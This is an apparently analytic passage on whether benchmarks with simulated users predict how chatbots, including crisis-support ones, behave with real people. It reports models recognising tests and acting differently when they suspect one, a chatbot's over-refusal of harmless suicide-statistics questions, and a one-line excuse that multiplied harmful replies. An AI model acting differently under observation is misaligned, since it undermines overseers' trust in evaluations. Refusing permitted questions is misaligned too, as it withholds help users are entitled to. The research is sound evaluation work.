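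Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance, and chose the most revealing questions for each model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. All three companies have since released stronger models, which probably do better still.

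These figures don't apply directly to a crisis benchmark. Many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, and many of the real ones were coding sessions, so the kind of task was a clue. The assistant's style mattered too. In a separate experiment on real transcripts, which model had written the assistant's replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, and a model that can answer correctly when asked may never consider the question while talking to a user.

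Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition in the internal activity of six models rather than asking them. The models processed either real messages from WildChat or questions from an honesty test. In every model, an internal signal distinguished the two, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's answers on the honesty test contained even a weak hint that it suspected a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers did.

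Counting such remarks can therefore miss cases of recognition. But the internal signal may partly reflect the difference in subject between WildChat messages and honesty questions. A crisis service could get a relevant figure by mixing benchmark transcripts with real ones on the same subjects, with the texters' consent, and measuring how well the models it is considering tell them apart.

### When recognition changes behaviour

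Recognising a simulated conversation distorts a model's score only if the model behaves differently as a result. A chatbot might offer an emergency number more readily when a conversation resembles safety tests from its training. It might also be less careful if it treats the user as fictional.

The size of the distortion depends on both recognition and behaviour. Let r_test be the share of benchmark conversations that the chatbot takes for tests, and r_real the share of real conversations that it wrongly takes for tests. Let f_test be its failure rate when it suspects a test and f_real its failure rate when it doesn't. If the conversations are otherwise equally difficult, then

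real failure rate − benchmark failure rate = (r_test − r_real) × (f_real − f_test)

Suppose a chatbot classifies 60% of benchmark conversations and 10% of real ones as tests. If it fails in 4% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10% of the others, its failure rate will be 6.4% on the benchmark and 9.4% in real use. If the classification didn't affect its behaviour, the two rates would be equal, however accurate the classification was.

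Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. However, an obviously artificial request might prompt both the remark and the refusal. The paper also cites experiments in which manipulating a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. These are better evidence that recognition itself can affect behaviour.

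Other research has found little or no effect in most models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied by more than 1 percent when they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a 2026 study in which models' remarks about being tested had a limited effect on what they did. Both studies used only English.

How often models remark that they are being tested varies widely. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was below 1% for models that don't write out their reasoning. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would not have been reliable.

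Most of this research concerns harmful requests, honesty and similar subjects, so the size of the effect in crisis conversations is unknown. A chatbot may also score well on simulated callers without recognising that they are simulated, because a caller who states a suicide plan in the first message makes the task easier. To tell whether recognition or the easier task explains a good score, researchers would need to compare real and simulated messages that express the same danger equally plainly. Tests built from real users' conversations, like those of Williams and colleagues, keep the users' own words, although the chatbot's earlier replies may be in an older model's style.

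## Experiments that replace simulated users with people

A simulated user can differ from a real one in ways that don't affect a chatbot's score. To find out whether the differences matter, researchers can keep the chatbot and the tasks the same, replace the simulated users with people, and compare the results. Teams have done this for medical advice, customer service, maths tutoring and help with writing. These subjects are quite different from crisis support, but the experiments provide the most direct evidence so far on whether simulated conversations predict results with people.

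### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five actions, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might be causing the symptoms.

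The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose an action and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later ran a version in which GPT-4o played the participants.

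| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| GPT-4o playing the people | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the best action.

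The scoring may exaggerate the drop in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have named more when asked for every relevant one. On the question about the best action, which had only one right answer, the drop was much smaller, at about 12 percentage points, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant.

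### Where the conversations broke down

Some of the failures happened because users didn't give the models the information they needed. In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out important details. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with a gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

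Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar terms, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

More of the failures happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. These conditions came up in about two thirds of conversations but appeared in only about a third of users' final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

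This second kind of failure depends on what the user does next, which Raman and colleagues say no benchmark can test. On a crisis line, the equivalent would be a chatbot that gives the right emergency number to someone who then doesn't call it.

### Simulated patients and exam questions

The researchers checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. For several scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the matching exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

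In the simulated trial, GPT-4o received a scenario, the two questions, and instructions to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and consult the chatbot. It held ten conversations per scenario with each of the three models, 300 in all. The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing the best action.

The simulated patients were also much more consistent than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the best action either every time or never.

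Bean and colleagues then compared human and simulated accuracy scenario by scenario. A slope of 1 for the line relating the two would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. For choosing an action, the slopes for the three models were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which gives no sign of a relationship. The slopes for actions may make the simulation look worse than it was, because scores of 0% and 100% flatten the line even when people and simulated patients find the same scenarios hard. Ten scenarios per model are also too few to rule out a weak relationship for conditions.

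The trial tested one simulator with one set of instructions, so a better simulator might have predicted the results more accurately. The chatbots are also out of date, since participants used them between August and October 2024 and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using those models would do better.

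### People with real symptoms

A later study tested a remedy for the first kind of failure. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked more questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used standard questions from medical training, and two let the model decide what to ask.

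The versions that asked more questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one led by the user. A list of diagnoses counted as accurate if its top five included the one a clinician had given the participant. Letting the model choose its own questions (72%) worked about as well as using the standard ones (78%), and the difference could be due to chance.

These results support the Oxford explanation that chatbots often fail because users leave out information, and suggest better interviewing can help. However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it, so the study doesn't address the second kind of failure. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis that the researchers could check the list against.

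### Customers played by people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a similar comparison with a much newer chatbot and many more simulators. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent changes flights or handles shop orders. The agent can search and edit a database and must follow the company's policies. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people on each task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

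They compared the customers' behaviour in four areas.

- **Communication style.** Among human customers' messages, 29.0% had three words or fewer and 15.3% contained a polite expression. For GPT-4o playing the customer, the figures were 1.0% and 49.0%.
- **Information.** Simulators gave more details at once. UserLM-8b, the specially trained simulator that Mehri and colleagues also tested, included 4.8 names, order numbers and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.
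- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did (14.6% of messages against 7.3%), while UserLM-8b expressed it less than half as often.
- **Reaction to errors.** People were more likely to complain or accuse the agent of something. GPT-4o suggested a different approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

In one task, the agent had opened the wrong flight reservation. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right one and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had open. However, the study measured reactions by applying word lists to every message, which doesn't establish that a particular error caused a particular reaction.

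For each feature, the researchers doubled the smaller of the simulated and human figures, divided it by the sum of the two, and multiplied by 100, so identical figures score 100. The score for GPT-4o's politeness is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. The score for each area is the average over its features.

The researchers also compared the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap between the two rates at each level. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, is the expected calibration error. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones with simulated customers, but on 80% and 60% with people. If the two levels have equal numbers of tasks, the overall success rate is 70% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.10.

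Finally, people and language models rated the same conversations on a questionnaire. The User-Sim Index (USI) combines everything into one score out of 100:

USI = (style + information + clarification + reaction + ratings + 100 × (1 − calibration error)) / 6

The researchers also scored each group of human participants against the others, to show how high the index could reasonably go.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
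|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.172 | 0.096 |
| **USI** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **73.5** | **71.2** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest USI of any simulator, at 76.0 compared with 92.7 for people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

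The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode" that hides how the agent copes with impatience and missing information.

GPT-5.1 also gave inflated satisfaction ratings. Its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18%, though it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Easier customers can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations.

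### Resemblance and prediction in the User-Sim Index

The index combines how closely simulated users resemble people with how well they predict the agent's results. Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1's score and the human score, and calibration error for only about 4%. The style features include how often a customer uses a dash, which probably has little effect on whether the agent finds the right booking.

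A simulator can also behave more like people but be worse at predicting an agent's success rate. GPT-5.1 averaged 71.5 across the four areas of behavior, compared with 65.7 for GPT-4o, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large. GPT-4o's error was close to the error between groups of people. If a company only wanted to forecast its agent's success rate, GPT-4o would have been the better choice despite its lower USI.

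Instructing GPT-5-mini to act more like a person didn't help. Zhou and colleagues told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and gave less information at the start, as intended, but it also became too uncertain and used even more dashes. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

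The success rates that simulated customers inflated also have a construct validity problem, because they were already a poor guide to what people thought of the service. τ-bench measures success with an automatic check that includes the final state of the database. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

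### Which people the simulator stands for

Results also depend on which people take part. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers in 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 participants.

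| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, AAVE | All | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, and the simulator predicted their results less accurately. The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 33.4% for AAVE speakers and 52.1% for the other group, but only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Because the two groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show that dialect alone was responsible. Differences between countries were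 not statistically significant.

A benchmark with a single simulated customer would have hidden these differences, and its result could change with a different simulator. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated customers made the agent look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. The first result may be partly due to how they chose the tasks. They called a task hardest if the agent failed it in all five trial runs with a simulated customer, and the success rate with American participants on these tasks was 30.8%. An agent with a true success rate of 31% would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. This doesn't explain why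 the success rate on moderately difficult tasks was 60% with simulated customers but only 39.0% with American participants. There were just three tasks at each level, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the failures with simulated customers might spend too much time on the agent's database errors and too little on helping customers explain what they want.

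### Simulators with user profiles

Profiles of individual users can make simulators better at predicting how people will rate a chatbot. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 online workers had 909 conversations with nine models, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document, and rated each model from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the models' replies.

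With basic instructions, GPT-4o wrote messages that were too long and polite. The researchers then gave it a profile of each user, based on that person's real conversation. A profile could include what the user knew, what they wanted and how they wrote. The researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of model and problem difficulty in maths, and of model and document type in writing, which gave 27 averages per task. With the best profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as human ones.

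These results are good because little improvement was possible. Even on the original human conversations, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of only 0.83 with the users' own ratings for maths and 0.89 for documents. So for maths, replacing the person with a profiled simulator added little to the rating model's error.

The improvement may not carry over to new users. Each profile came from the conversation that the simulator was about to imitate, and some profiles included that conversation's range of message lengths. A service testing a new chatbot doesn't have its future users' conversations. It could make profiles from earlier users, but Dou and colleagues did not test whether profiles from one group predict another group's ratings. Two weak models may also account for much of the correlation on documents, because people gave all the others similar ratings. The correlation therefore may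 not show whether simulated users can help a charity choose between several good models.

The contrast with GPT-5-mini's failure on τ-bench suggests that profiles of particular people are more useful than general instructions to act like a human. Researchers need real conversations before they can create these profiles, just as they do for Hammond's matched artificial cases.

### When the test makes a model look worse

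So far the simulated conversations have mostly made chatbots look too good. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, is about whether a test made a chatbot look too bad. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave the service 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios and had it choose from four levels of urgency. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of responses to emergencies.

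Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that this was more like an exam than a conversation. The prompt required the model to answer with a single letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and did not allow it to ask clarifying questions. The 51.6% also came from variations on only four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

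In their first experiment, the researchers used 17 scenarios of their own. Five leading models averaged 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when they replied freely to messages written in a patient's style. For one asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models each chose the right letter in zero to six of 25 attempts, but all three recommended emergency care every time when they replied freely.

An early version of the paper concluded that natural interaction improves the models' performance. The current version withdraws this as a general claim because a second experiment suggested the opposite. In that experiment, six models answered the original 60 cases, and the researchers varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately.

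| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Accuracy | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The most natural combination, a patient's message with a free-form answer, now gave the worst results, but much of this may be due to the scoring. In every emergency scored as rated too low, the two LLM judges had classified the answer as C, care within 24 to 48 hours. These answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a home blood test result was high. A doctor who checked 23 answers, many chosen because they were hard to classify, considered 20 safe.

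In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the patient hadn't yet given. 37% contained a direct question, but the test ended before the patient could answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore don't regard their free-text test as natural either, and recommend adding scripted replies from the patient.

No patients took part in either experiment, so we can't tell which format best reflects how ChatGPT Health performs in real use. But the results show that an artificial format can raise or lower a score, even when the cases and models stay the same. A crisis service therefore can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount for lack of realism.

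### People playing a part

Most of the people in these experiments were also acting. The Oxford participants were not ill, and the τ-bench participants had no real flights booked. Their conversations are role-play data, so comparing them with simulated conversations doesn't show the full difference between simulation and real use.

Asking people to act out a scenario could make the results look worse than they would be in real use. Someone with gallstones knows where the pain is and can answer a question about it without rereading a page of instructions. They also have a better reason to keep asking questions than a participant who receives £2.25 for the study. Some of the customer errors that Seshadri and colleagues found may also come from participants misreading the assigned task, a mistake real customers can't make.

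Results may also be worse in real use. The scenarios gave participants a clear description of their symptoms, while patients have to describe their own. Bean and colleagues point out that their design leaves out the stress of deciding what to do about one's own life-threatening symptoms. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be less able or less willing to follow advice than a calm volunteer.

Quality checks may have removed some of the variety among participants. On τ-bench, GPT-5 screened the human conversations and rejected those in which the person hadn't followed the instructions well. In a test on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it was more likely to reject careless or confused participants, the remaining ones probably behaved more like the simulators than the full group did.

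These weaknesses matter less for comparisons within a study than for applying its success rates elsewhere. In the Oxford trial, chatbot users and the control group acted out the same scenarios, so acting alone can't explain why the control group named more relevant conditions.

Some designs require less acting. Dou and colleagues let participants choose their own maths problems and writing topics. The Fitbit users had real symptoms. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with the purchase outcomes of real customers, who were deciding whether to spend their own money.

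As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. A crisis charity could do this with trained volunteers before any texter uses the system. Bean and colleagues would go further, testing a system in increasingly realistic conditions once it succeeds with people acting out scenarios. By their standard, none of the three chatbots in the Oxford trial was ready for that step.

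## Evidence from deployed systems

Once a chatbot is in service, its operator can see what real users write and how the system replies. An ecological audit checks the system's behaviour in a sample of these conversations and compares it with the system's benchmark results. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) proposed this method in *Beyond Simulations* and applied it to 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. They also ran four published safety tests on Ash and concluded that it failed far more often on the tests than in real use. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears, because the tests and the audit measured different things.

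### Four safety tests

Stamatis and colleagues gave the tests to Ash and three versions of GPT-5, sending each prompt 100 times. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The table shows the main results on suicide and self-harm.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |
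| 10 prompts from a campaign group | Harmful replies | 0.4% | 12.0% | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| The same 10, plus an excuse | Harmful replies | 10.0% | 13.0% | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Plainly dangerous requests | Unsafe replies | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scripted attempts to get round a refusal | Unsafe replies | 0.09% | 0% | 0.27% | 1.1% |

The 11.3% in the first row is not a failure rate, because a good chatbot should answer some of the 30 questions directly. Clinicians had rated the questions by risk, from requests for national statistics, which a chatbot should answer, to questions about lethal methods, which it should decline. Ash answered directly once in 1,100 attempts at the two riskiest groups of questions. Of its 338 direct answers, 293 were to four questions asking for advice or resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, where the person usually needs a direct answer.

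Ash was too cautious on this test. It directly answered only 5% of the safest questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, while the GPT models answered all of them. GPT-5's rate of direct answers fell steadily from 100% on the safest questions to 0% on the most dangerous, while Ash's never rose above 27%, although Stamatis and colleagues write that Ash adjusted its directness to the risk more appropriately than the general-purpose models.

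In the second test, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Ash gave 4 harmful replies in 1,000 at first and 100 in 1,000 after a second message saying that the information was for a presentation. That one-sentence excuse raised the rate 25-fold. The 1,000 replies came from only ten prompts, so the figures are precise for those prompts but are weak evidence about others.

All the models nearly always passed the last two tests, so these tests can't separate good models from better ones. The scripted test also has the fixed-transcript problem, since in some later messages the user thanks the chatbot for a list that it may have refused to write.

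The paper's abstract reports rates of 0.4% to 11.27% for Ash on suicide and self-harm, compared with 29.0% to 54.4% for general-purpose models. Ash's range excludes the two tests it almost always passed. The range for general-purpose models combines GPT-5.2's result on one test with GPT-5's on another. Across all three GPT models, the rates on those two tests ran from 12.0% to 67.7%.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

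Ash uses two layers of protection. Slingshot AI trained the conversational model to give crisis resources, such as a hotline number, when a user is at risk. A separate classifier screens the user's messages, and a language model checks any messages the classifier flags. If the check confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

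The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. An LLM judge checked each session four times for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by using psychologists' ratings. When the judge flagged a session that the classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed in 97% of cases.

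| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, sessions the classifier also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sessions sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Sessions with confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed sessions without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three missed sessions involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away.

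The audit also found behaviour that a scriptwriter would be unlikely to invent. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. Later the user wrote only in the code. The classifier didn't trigger, but the conversational model recognised the code and provided crisis resources.

### Why the two sets of numbers don't compare

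The three missed sessions are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. Neither percentage is comparable to the test results. Every test prompt concerned a dangerous subject, whereas most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. The 800 flagged sessions are a better denominator, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of them.

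The tests and the audit also defined failure differently. The tests mostly counted replies that gave out dangerous information, while the audit counted sessions in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. A session passed the audit if the classifier displayed a banner, regardless of what Ash wrote below it. No psychologist read the 456 sessions that passed this way.

Finally, the researchers tested the conversational model without the classifier but audited the two together. The 80 confirmed sessions that the classifier missed are the closest the audit comes to testing the model alone. The model failed in 3 of them, or about 4% (95% interval roughly 1% to 11%), which is no longer far below the test results. However, these sessions were probably subtler than average, and the failures were still of a different kind.

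The same figures roughly show how much each layer contributes. If all 456 sessions the classifier caught involved real risk, the audit found 536 such sessions, of which the classifier missed about 15%. The conversational model gave crisis resources in all but three of the missed sessions. A benchmark of either layer alone would therefore misjudge this system.

Stamatis and colleagues describe their failure rate as a lower bound, because nobody reviewed the 19,200 sessions that the judge didn't flag. Some misses are likely because the judge's instructions excluded ambiguous language alone and urges to self-harm that the user was resisting with coping strategies. A texter who writes only "better there tbh", like the father in the invented example, might well be missed. The instructions also included a statement that the detection system had not flagged the session, which was false for hundreds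 of sessions and could have made the judge less likely to flag anything.

If psychologists had read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions and found no missed risk, the rule of three would limit the number of sessions with missed risk to about 58 in 19,200. That limit is loose, but the present audit provides none. The December result also can't show that Ash improved, because the judge's stricter threshold sent far fewer doubtful sessions to the psychologists.

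The audit didn't measure false alarms either. This gap is significant because the chatbot avoided most harmless questions about suicide, and the judge's instructions describe a mistaken flag as distressing and damaging to trust.

Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which has the best access to the evidence and also an interest in the result. To their credit, they published counts and judge instructions detailed enough to expose most of these problems. The audit supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes, namely that the complete system almost always provided crisis resources when the judge flagged suicide or self-harm risk in a real session.

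### A simulated user trained on real sessions

Slingshot AI has also used its conversations to build a user simulator. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. Before each conversation, the simulator receives a user's profile, recent messages, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the real session it will imitate.

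This training made the simulator behave much more like Ash's users. When models without this training played users, they committed to a goal or a healthy action in about 40% of messages, compared with about 15% for real users, and were hardly ever aggressive. But the fine-tuned simulator relied on common phrases and lost some of the variety in how people write.

To restore it, Zhu and colleagues set the simulator against a second model, the discriminator, which learned to tell simulated sessions from real ones. After each user message t, the discriminator estimates the probability p that the session is real. The message's reward is the change in the logarithm of the odds:

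reward = ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) − ln(pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁))

If a message raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, its reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, and a message that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5 gets −1.39. The simulator writes eight alternatives to the messages with the highest and lowest rewards. The researchers pair an alternative that made the session look more real with one that made it look less real, and train the simulator to prefer the first. They then train a new discriminator on the improved simulator's sessions and repeat the process.

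After three rounds, team members could pick the real session from a pair only 55% of the time, down from 67% before the first round, where guessing would give 50%. The discriminator did better and could still detect many of the simulated users, although the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, measured ten turns into a conversation, fell from 0.80 to 0.34.

Zhu and colleagues then compared how often 14 versions of the chatbot caused problems for simulated and real users. GPT-5 searched both sets of conversations for more than 35 kinds of problem, such as repeated questions, made-up facts about the user and dismissive replies. The last column gives the KL divergence between the kinds of problem found with real and simulated users, where a lower value means a closer match.

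| Simulated user | Correlation with real problem rates | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After one adversarial round | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The fine-tuned simulator behaved more like real users than plain Llama did, but its conversations predicted real problems slightly less well. People found the third-round simulator hardest to detect, but the second-round simulator had the higher correlation. In the User-Sim Index, too, closer resemblance to real users did not mean better prediction.

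With only 14 chatbots, these correlations are uncertain. The 95% interval for 0.82 runs from about 0.5 to 0.94, and the one for 0.53 from about zero to 0.83, so the advantage of adversarial training could be much smaller than it appears. The researchers also identified the second-round simulator as the best from these same 14 results, so a new set of chatbots would give a fairer test.

Most of the problems were everyday faults, and failure to follow the crisis protocol was one category among dozens. A high overall correlation therefore doesn't show that the simulator can predict failures with suicidal users. GPT-5 also judged both sides of the comparison, so any fault it regularly overlooks would be missing from both.

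Slingshot AI had trained new versions of three chatbots on simulated conversations to make them cause fewer problems. It then ran A/B tests, giving some real users the existing version and others the new one. As a second check on prediction, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated users.

| Chatbot | Problem rate with simulated users, old and new | Problem rate with real users, old and new |
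|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65%, 3.25% | 2.71%, 3.56% |
| B | 2.42%, 2.87% | 2.32%, 2.64% |
| C | 1.78%, 2.13% | 1.54%, 1.42% |

The old versions' problem rates were very close with simulated and real users, and both methods put the three chatbots in the same order. The simulations also correctly showed that the new version of A was worse. The paper reports consistent trends for all three chatbots, but C's problem rate rose with simulated users and fell slightly with real ones. B's increase and C's decrease with real users were both small enough to be due to chance.

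This comparison used the fine-tuned simulator from before the adversarial rounds, so it can't show that those rounds improved prediction. It also included no change that clearly worked, so a simulator that made every new version look worse would have done just as well. A developer who trusted such a simulator would discard good updates along with bad ones.

### Transluce's simulated users

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a much broader evaluation, based on 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

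OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce help that few outside evaluators get: anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic. It also used anonymised data about real traffic, human labels and automated checks to test how reliable its simulators and judges were. Its MHUsage dataset describes how people really use the chatbots for mental health, in a form designed to protect privacy.

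Other benchmark makers can compare their simulated users against MHUsage. The dataset also makes Hammond's matched artificial cases more feasible for researchers who will never see the original conversations, although they can match only the features that the dataset describes.

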